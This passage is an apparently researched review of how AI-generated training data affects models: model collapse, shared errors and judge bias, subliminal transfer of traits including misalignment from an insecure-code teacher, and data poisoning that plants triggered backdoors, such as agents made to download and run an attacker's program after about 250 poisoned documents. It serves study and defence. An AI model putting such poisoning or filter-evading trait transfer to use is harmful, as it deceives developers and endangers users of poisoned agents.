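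This argument assumes that each generation's text replaces everything before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if developers add the new text to the old data instead. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers then trained a fresh model either on that collection alone or on it combined with all the earlier data.

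When new text replaced the old, the models got steadily worse at predicting real stories from the collection. By the eighth generation, one was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept all the data, later models did as well as the first or slightly better. Those models also had more data to train on, but that does not explain the difference, because when the researchers replaced the old data with a growing amount of new text, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

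GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well models preserve the variety of human writing. Keeping old data also worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its errors still grew, though slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

### The mathematics of keeping the original data

The same researchers explained the difference with linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each example has d input numbers, x, and a label

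y = x · w* + noise,

where w* is the true relationship and the noise has an average of zero and a variance of σ². The first model estimates w* from T real examples. It then produces new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the second model learns from those, and so on. The test error is the average squared error of the model's predictions on new examples, leaving out the noise that no model could predict.

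If each set of labels replaces the last, every generation adds its own random error to the ones it inherited. The formula for this case comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. After n generations the test error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n,

which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the labels from generation i make up only 1/i of the data when they first enter, so their noise shifts the estimate by 1/i as much. The error is squared, so its contribution shrinks to 1/i², and the total is

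σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the test error is at most

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × π²/6.

With σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, the first factor is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The tenth model's error is then 1.0 if the data are replaced and about 0.155 if they accumulate.

These formulas assume that the noise averages out to zero, but the same equations can also show the effect of a systematic bias. Suppose that every model shifts the labels it produces by a fixed amount b, on top of any error it already had. If the data are replaced each round, the total shift grows by b each round. If the data accumulate, the total shift is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows very slowly but has no upper limit.

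| Generation | Random error, data replaced | Random error, data kept | Total bias, data replaced | Total bias, data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.155 | 9b | 1.9b |
| 100 | 10 | 0.163 | 99b | 4.2b |

Even a mistake made only once can persist. If the first model shifts its labels by b and no later model adds a bias of its own, keeping the original data halves the error in the second generation. The error then stays at half in every later generation, because each new model copies it into the labels it adds. Keeping the original data therefore protects well against random decay but much less against a teacher's consistent errors. Language models are far more complicated than linear regression, so these figures only illustrate the difference.

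### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 publications and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in the model's error on real data, which can be any rise, a catastrophic rise or a rise without limit. Under four others, a model has collapsed if its output loses nearly all variety, loses rare cases, loses or blurs together whole kinds of data, or includes things that the original data would never contain. Under the eighth, collapse means that extra data stop helping as much as they should.

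Two groups therefore interpreted the same result differently. Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar problem in the 2023 version of the Shumailov paper. One of its experiments trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. The models' error on real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5 to 50 percent above its starting level. The paper still counted this as collapse, because later models had learned from earlier models' errors and begun to produce text that the original model never would.

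This is the most relevant of the eight definitions for someone worried about false labels, because a model can stay fluent and keep a steady average score while its training data slowly fill with false statements.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially developers throwing away all their old data, but that losing rare material is a real threat. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the paper with Gerstgrasser, so the two papers are not independent. Their main point is still convincing, because no sensible developer would delete a good collection of human writing just because newer text was available.

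*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still do worse than one trained only on real data, because the synthetic data eventually outweighs the real data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that having several different models helps prevent a gradual narrowing of ideas. It also cites earlier findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on experiments with tiny models.

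*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model collapses if it is trained, directly or through other models, on the output of a model that has no stable source of information. A model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing, as long as its teacher learns only from stable sources. This fits the earlier results, because original data that nobody deletes are a stable source. But a stable source can be wrong. A teacher that always gives the same false date won't cause collapse, and its students will all learn that date.

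### Different models with the same wrong answers

An obvious way to catch a teacher's mistakes is to ask other models. This works well only if the other models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same answer on questions both got wrong, which excludes agreement that comes from both being right.

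| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if the models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Like the name Bredolab on Panda's test file, the shared mistakes strongly suggest a common origin, but they don't show whether it was distillation, a licence or the same model under two names.

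Most pairs of models could agree on wrong answers without a teacher model being involved. Different developers train on much of the same web text, so their models will pick up the same popular misconceptions. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so even unrelated models should agree more often than if they guessed at random. Comparing models with random guessing therefore exaggerates how much of their agreement comes from shared data or teachers.

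More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions if their mistakes are unrelated, and the formula for κ subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared models only with those of other developers, to reduce the influence of distillation within a company. Distillation between companies, which Anthropic alleges, could still affect the results.

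Wrong answer keys may explain part of the trend. If a test marks the wrong option as correct, two good models will both choose the right one, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of the supposed mistakes of better models. Neither study used models from 2026, so it is unclear how strong the trend is now.

### Judges that favour their own students

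Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. A judge without an answer key can only compare those answers with its own. Kim and colleagues tested how this affects grades by using models' own answers as the key. A judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It also marked down right answers to questions it got wrong, so it underrated more accurate models.

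Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 percent of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which were scored against an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. The judge had overrated both models and ranked the weaker one higher. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

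A judge can favour its own student in the same way. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage, because the judge's preferences leak into the student through the training data and raise the student's score. To measure it, they took two students trained by different teachers and asked each teacher to judge which student's answers were better. Suppose a student wins 60 percent of the comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other teacher does. The average is 50 percent, and the figure from its own teacher is 20 percent above that average. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess across the two students.

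The score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 when both had taught copies of the small model Mistral 7B. That is roughly the difference between winning 62 percent of comparisons and winning 38 percent. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero. Perhaps those two judges rate the same style highly, in which case neither would favour its own student by much.

Leakage also persisted through a second round of teaching. Li and colleagues had a student generate training data for a new student, and the original teachers judged the result. The leakage score was still 19.3 percent when the new student learned from the same prompts and 22.3 percent when the prompts were different. The score was 8.9 percent when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and 2.8 percent when they were from a different series of the same family.

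The judges did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to pick out their own students' answers. Much of the favouritism came from style and layout. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers in a different style but keeping their content cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The score was also much lower, at 5.2 percent, when students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of from the teacher's own answers.

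The effect on public rankings may be small. Three Vicuna models, which are related to GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard that used GPT-4 as its judge than on one based on people's votes. Three models are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the two leaderboards differ in other ways.

### How much a second model's agreement is worth

Suppose a developer keeps a teacher's answer only if a second model gives the same answer. Each model is right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 percent of questions, and they will pick the same wrong option on a third of those. Only about 2 percent of the answers the developer keeps will be false.

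Now suppose that the models tend to get the same questions wrong, so that both are wrong on 12 percent of all questions, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, as in the Helm data. They will agree on a wrong answer to 7.2 percent of all questions and on the right answer to 72 percent. Of the answers that the developer keeps, 7.2/79.2, or about 9 percent, will be false. The check still helps, since 20 percent of the teacher's original answers were false, but it lets through more than four times as many errors as the developer might expect.

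Adding more models of the same kind has little effect, for the same reason that a sixth product with Bitdefender's engine adds little to a VirusTotal report. The formula for the effective number of votes also applies to models, but to use it a developer needs questions whose answers come from a source other than the models, such as human experts or a test of whether a program runs.

It makes sense to choose a checker from a different family than the teacher, and to avoid one that learned from the teacher's outputs. But most developers don't disclose their training data, so a team may not know when a checker has learned from the teacher. For example, if the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's outputs, a team that uses Kimi K3 to check Claude's answers is getting a less independent check than it may believe.

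## How traits pass through data that never mentions them

A student model can acquire a teacher's trait, such as a preference for owls, from lists of numbers that contain no words. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Checking the teacher's answers can miss such a trait because it catches only mistakes that appear in them. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

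### From owls to numbers and back

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same model. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction that applies to the whole conversation) telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues thousands of short lists of random numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The other copy, the student, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies without seeing the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

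In Cloud and colleagues' main test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano chose the owl about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards. Traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning about maths problems.

The researchers also tested a more dangerous trait, misalignment. They fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, after which it tended to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had it write number lists and removed any numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the rest gave misaligned answers nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for control students. Hughes's news report *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its headline from a misaligned answer. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned,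 so training on numbers does not cause misalignment by itself.

Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the numbers, and none could identify the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). The order of the numbers seemed to matter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that shuffling the numbers across all of a teacher's replies sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

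The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A Qwen student learned almost nothing from GPT-4o's numbers. Transfer sometimes worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that may have a common origin. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the signal depends on something that copies of a model share.

### The theorem

They supported this conclusion with a proof. Let f(x, θ) be the outputs of a model with parameters θ for an input x. The teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀. Let L be a loss that is lower when a model has more of the trait. The teacher takes a small training step that lowers L, which changes its parameters by εΔ, where ε is small and Δ = −∇L(θ₀) is the direction in which L falls fastest.

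The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all, by lowering the average of

½ ‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀ + εΔ)‖².

Write J(x) for the table of numbers that describes how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. At the start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJ(x)Δ. One training step of size η therefore changes the student's parameters by about

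Δₛ = ηε × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

To see whether this change goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the two:

Δ · Δₛ = ηε × average of ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, whatever the inputs are, and so the student does not move away from the teacher's trait. Unless the product is zero, a small enough step lowers L, and the student acquires a little of the trait.

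A model with only two parameters, u and v, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's preference for owls from numbers alone. The preference for owls is u, and the model's number output is u + v. Teacher and student both start with u and v at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its u to 0.1, which raises its number output to 0.1. The student is trained only to match that output. Raising u and raising v help equally, so training raises both to 0.05. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, and it has half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student were built differently, with a number output of v − u, the same training would lower its preference for owls.

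Cloud and colleagues showed the same thing with a small image classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes their network, which has one set of outputs for recognising handwritten digits and another set with no purpose. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to copy the teacher's purposeless outputs on random noise, yet it can then recognise digits if it started with the same parameters as the teacher.

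The theorem covers much less than the experiments with language models. It assumes identical starting parameters and very small steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a larger change in the teacher strengthens the signal at first but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers. The proof also covers only one step, although *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the student in the image classifier experiment kept moving in a helpful direction over many steps. In the owl experiment, the trait came from a prompt rather than a change to the teacher's parameters. The proof allows any choice of inputs, but it doesn't cover the filtering used in the experiments, which removes some of the teacher's outputs. The theorem explains why subliminal learning is possible between copies of a model, but it doesn't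 prove that such learning must happen in a particular experiment or that it can't happen between different models.

### Does it depend on LoRA?

Most experiments with openly available models train the student with LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original table of parameters W₀ unchanged and adds a restricted correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two narrow tables, r is their width (the rank) and α sets the size of the correction. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million parameters, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 64,000. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters directly.

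*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested students at many LoRA ranks and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ones. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Full fine-tuning transferred nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found no transfer with full fine-tuning. In the second paper's experiments, the student also needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

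Both groups had tested too few settings. Feng (2026) pointed out in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that different ranks need different learning rates, which control the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate throughout. With a suitable rate, low ranks worked well. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 examples, but at 250,000 every rank transferred the trait, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as its data grew to a million. Repeating the original 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than going twice through 25,800 different ones.

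Tang and colleagues then got transfer in a small model, Pythia-160M, using full fine-tuning and the simplest, non-adaptive optimiser, although this needed a much higher learning rate. Neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser is therefore necessary, and calling the effect an "artifact" is too strong. But LoRA seems to make the effect appear with much less data.

Training settings may also explain why results for the same model differ so widely. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe, who tuned the settings for each model and used 30,000 examples, reported Llama 3.1 student models that named the target animal almost 100 percent of the time.

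Nief and colleagues' other main finding has held up better. They found that the trait often appears only if the student is tested with the same system prompt it was trained with. One Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent with its usual system prompt, but in only 12.9 percent with an empty one. A developer who tests a student with a different prompt could easily miss the trait.

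### What the numbers carry

A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. This signal would be semantic, meaning it depends on associations the model learned from human writing, and a clever reader could in principle find it. Alternatively, the system prompt might alter the teacher's choice of numbers through accidental connections among its parameters, and only a model with the same connections could then link the numbers to cats.

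Hadley and Gultepe tested the second explanation by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on learned associations, noise should weaken it, but the change in animal preference became 1.9 times as large in a small Google Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait, but it doesn't prove that traits mainly pass this way in ordinary models. Noise might also make a student easier to change in general.

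An earlier explanation focused on individual numbers. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* showed that telling a model to love a certain number could make it prefer a particular animal, apparently because its probabilities for the two words rise and fall together. Schrodi and colleagues later found that traits still transferred without these linked numbers. In their experiments, most of the signal came from the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers.

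Tang and colleagues tested whether transfer depended on the order of the numbers. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI. The signal thus seems to lie partly in the numbers' frequencies, more so in some models than in others. The earlier shuffling result is therefore less general than it first appeared.

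The connections between traits and numbers may be accidental, but they show some regularity. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 colours and found that teachers whose number frequencies shifted in similar ways tended to have similar effects on their students, with a correlation of 0.63. For cities and animals the correlation was 0.36. Hadley and Gultepe argue that a prompt about tigers and a prompt about lions need not produce similar numbers, but these results suggest that related traits can leave related traces, even in numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

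### What changes inside the student

Blank and colleagues looked for the trait in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged the difference that the teacher's system prompt made to these activations. This average is a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the vector. Reversing that shift eliminated more than half of the trait. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

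The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. In one Qwen model, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on its favourite animal, and students trained on numbers didn't acquire these preferences either. Tang and colleagues found a similar relationship in their models, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly each teacher expressed its preference, which is easier to measure.

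Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about what students learn from a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe found that the student's change resembled a steering vector only when the teacher had been steered with one. However, they compared the student's change with a vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues compared it with the difference the system prompt made while the teacher was preparing to write numbers. The second comparison is closer to what the student could learn from the data, so the results may not conflict.

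### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested whether a teacher and student need a common origin for a trait to pass between them, using families of small models whose developers had varied one thing at a time. Some pairs had the same initial parameters but read their pretraining data in a different order, while others differed in their initial parameters, data, size or design. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows how common successes were and how much the probability rose in them compared with a matching control.

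| Teacher and student | Share of students that beat every control | Median rise among these (percentage points) | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, only the data order differs | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, only the initial parameters differ | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both differ | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
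| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, initial parameters and data differ | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

None of these shared properties is strictly necessary. Among Pythia models that differed in both initial parameters and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance alone would rarely produce more than about 586. This result contradicts Hadley and Gultepe's claim that subliminal learning requires shared initial parameters. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives conditions under which transfer can happen.

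The effect was much weaker between different models. The median rise in the fourth row is less than a fortieth of that in the first, even though it excludes the students that failed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Transfer between copies of the same model is still by far the greater risk when the data consist of numbers.

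Transfer was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. In this experiment, the student wrote the text and the teacher gave probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of this transfer can therefore be explained by the probabilities for animal names, which a filter that checks only the text would miss.

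A model can also pass on traits readily without readily acquiring them. Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. If a test finds that a trait doesn't pass from one model to another, that is therefore only weak evidence that traits won't pass in the other direction.

### Broad prompts and ordinary text

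Preferences can pass between unrelated models much more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, while giving brief answers to general questions. They removed answers that mentioned the target, then any in which a language model detected a positive attitude towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

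Student models from several companies still acquired the preference. After training on pro-Reagan data from Google's Gemma 3, Qwen3-14B showed the preference in 96 percent of its answers and Llama 3.1 in 74 percent, but Gemma 4 in only 6 percent. The corresponding students trained on clean data never showed it. Gemma 4 is the student most closely related to the teacher but showed the preference least often, so a common origin can't be the main explanation.

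The effect was much stronger when the questions were open-ended. With 5,000 answers to the most open-ended questions, more than half of the student's replies named the target. With narrower questions, the figure stayed below 20 percent. A request for a story gives a teacher many more ways to express an attitude than a request to convert a temperature. The effect depended more on the share of biased answers in the dataset than on their number, so mixing in clean data should reduce it.

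Whether this is subliminal learning is debatable. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post by the same team about similar experiments, acknowledges that its method "isn't strictly subliminal". The pro-UK teacher described winter as a grey tweed cloak, and the Catholic one compared homework to a crown of thorns. Models trained on human writing all learn such associations, whichever company made them. Students of the pro-Stalin teacher often preferred Lenin, and students of the Catholic teacher sometimes preferred Eastern Orthodoxy, which also suggests that the traits passed through the meaning of the text.

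One commenter wanted to call it "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal learning" for signals that don't cross between models. That seems a useful distinction, because a different model may be able to find associations in ordinary text. Another commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand examples from each dataset, without the most obvious ones, and explained how the experiment worked. The model correctly guessed the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* makes a similar distinction between text, where a human reader could in principle find the influence, and numbers, where the influence is harder to detect but rarely crosses between model families.

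### Related and opposite traits

A student may acquire a trait similar to the teacher's rather than the same one. Zhao and Zhong gave teachers 30 different colours, animals or cities to prefer, and measured how much each student's probability rose for all 30 answers. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3 percent of 900 cases, some other answer rose more than the teacher's favourite. In 56.4 percent, an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of green. These figures compare each answer with its own starting probability, so they don't mean that the student usually named the wrong favourite.

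Early in training, the student's preference increased for a group of related answers, and it became more specific later. Adding a second teacher with an opposed trait could sharpen the difference. A developer who checks for one trait may therefore miss a neighbouring one, especially after a short training run.

A teacher's attitude towards a subject transfers less reliably than the subject itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. Before training, the model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 percent of its answers. This rose to 42 percent for students of the teacher that loved cats and 39 percent for students of the one that hated them, so both groups seem to have learned mostly to mention cats. However, students of teachers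 that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely chose them as favourites.

These are all simple preferences. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues considered this a limitation of their study, and that research is still needed on how more complex traits transfer. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training run will pass on.

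### Finding the trait in the data or the weights

Although people can't read the trait in the numbers, the right model can help to recover it. If a teacher wrote a dataset under a hidden system prompt s*, then the same model should predict that dataset best when it is given s*. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, therefore search for the prompt s that minimises

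average of −log p(y | x, s),

where x is a request and y the teacher's reply. Trying every possible sentence would be hopeless. They first train an artificial prompt made of numbers, which need not correspond to real words, and ask the model to put it into words. They then build up a readable prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The method also worked on datasets from which students had learned almost nothing, so a trait can be present in the data even when a student doesn't acquire it. A change to the training method could then cause a student to acquire it. Hu and colleagues made Llama students acquire such preferences just by adding 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt.

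Amjith and colleagues instead examined the finished student. They compared its parameters with the original model's and scored 12,688 English words by how strongly the changes pointed towards each one. The hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for the other six, which were near misses, with "kitten" ahead of "cat" and "turquoise" ahead of "teal". The method needs no training data and could also distinguish students with a hidden trait from those without.

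These results are encouraging, but both groups tested datasets or students that they had deliberately given a trait, mostly one that a single word could describe. The prompts that Hu and colleagues recovered sometimes included invented details. A large mixed dataset may also contain several weak traits that no single prompt describes. Amjith and colleagues' method needs the parameters of both the student and its base model, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

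### What a content filter can remove

A filter works well against material that is recognisable in a single example, such as a sentence that praises owls, malicious advice or a reply in the wrong format. In Draganov and colleagues' data, a language model that had been told about the plan removed an answer that listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party, presumably because the phrase is British.

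A filter that judges each reply separately can miss a trait that is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Suppose a teacher's preference for owls raises the frequency of one number from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. In a single reply of ten numbers, the expected count rises from 0.10 to 0.11, which is too small a change for the filter to detect. In 10,000 such replies, it rises from 1,000 to 1,100, a difference that is easy to detect because random variation would typically be only about 31. Training can still pass on the trait because it adds up small influences from all the examples.

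A developer with a suitable clean dataset could find that particular shift by comparing the two datasets as a whole, but the comparison would not show that the shift had anything to do with owls. Even knowing the target may not be enough to prevent the transfer. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, including filters that had a full description of the method and a second model that rewrote every answer, and none reliably prevented it. Stricter filtering can also change the trait instead of removing it. In the team's earlier experiments, it reduced the preference for Catholicism, but students began to favour Eastern Orthodoxy.

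Replacing the suspect teacher's replies with another model's answers to the same questions would remove the first teacher's traces from the answers, but the new teacher would leave its own. For data such as numbers, choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's should greatly reduce the transfer of traits. This would help much less with open-ended text, because most models share the relevant associations.

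## How planted behaviours survive from model to model

A planted behaviour is one that somebody deliberately puts into a language model through its training data. Often the model shows the behaviour only after a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. Researchers call this kind of triggered behaviour a backdoor. To spread, a planted behaviour has to get into one model and then into other models that train on its outputs. Experiments suggest that the first step is surprisingly easy, but that the behaviour rarely spreads further unless the attacker has planned for that.

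### Poisoned training documents

Anyone can publish text that developers may later collect for pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

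One hundred poisoned documents were too few to plant the behaviour, but 250 were enough at every model size. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Adding clean data probably matters so little because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does not undo the model's response to it. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

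The pretraining result has limits. Gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour across the whole training process. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

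| Model size (parameters) | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt may be much lower. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of x per attempt would give

1 − (1 − x)³² = 0.927,

so x would be about 8 percent. That is still a serious risk, because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. A developer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

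The poison in this experiment came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model still issued the command on some prompts when poison made up only 0.0005 percent of the training data. That is 500,000 tokens, close to the amount that was enough to make models produce gibberish.

Larger models do not always retain more of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned to favour one name over another from poisoned public discussions. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. This may not conflict with larger models retaining more of a triggered command. A general preference affects ordinary answers, so fine-tuning can change it, whereas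 clean data never activate a triggered command. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which studies how much poison harms a model's predictions of clean text, finds that the harm depends on the stage of training as well as the model's size. Extrapolating from a few small models to the largest ones would be risky.

### Why triggered behaviours usually die out

Suppose a developer asks a poisoned teacher 100,000 ordinary questions and trains a student on the answers. If no question contains the trigger, the teacher answers all of them normally, and the student's training data contains no examples of the planted behaviour.

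In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a poisoned teacher model rarely produces the planted content when it answers ordinary prompts. They poisoned 2 percent of a teacher's training examples, had it answer such prompts, and measured the share of answers that contained the planted content, which they call the infection rate. With existing poisoning methods, this rate never exceeded 1.1 percent and was usually below 0.5 percent, even when the teacher almost always showed the behaviour in direct tests. They also examined more than four million prompts from public collections and found that at most 0.24 percent of the prompts in any collection were related to the poisoned topics. Adding more poison to the teacher's data would not raise the infection rate much, because the attacker does not choose the prompts.

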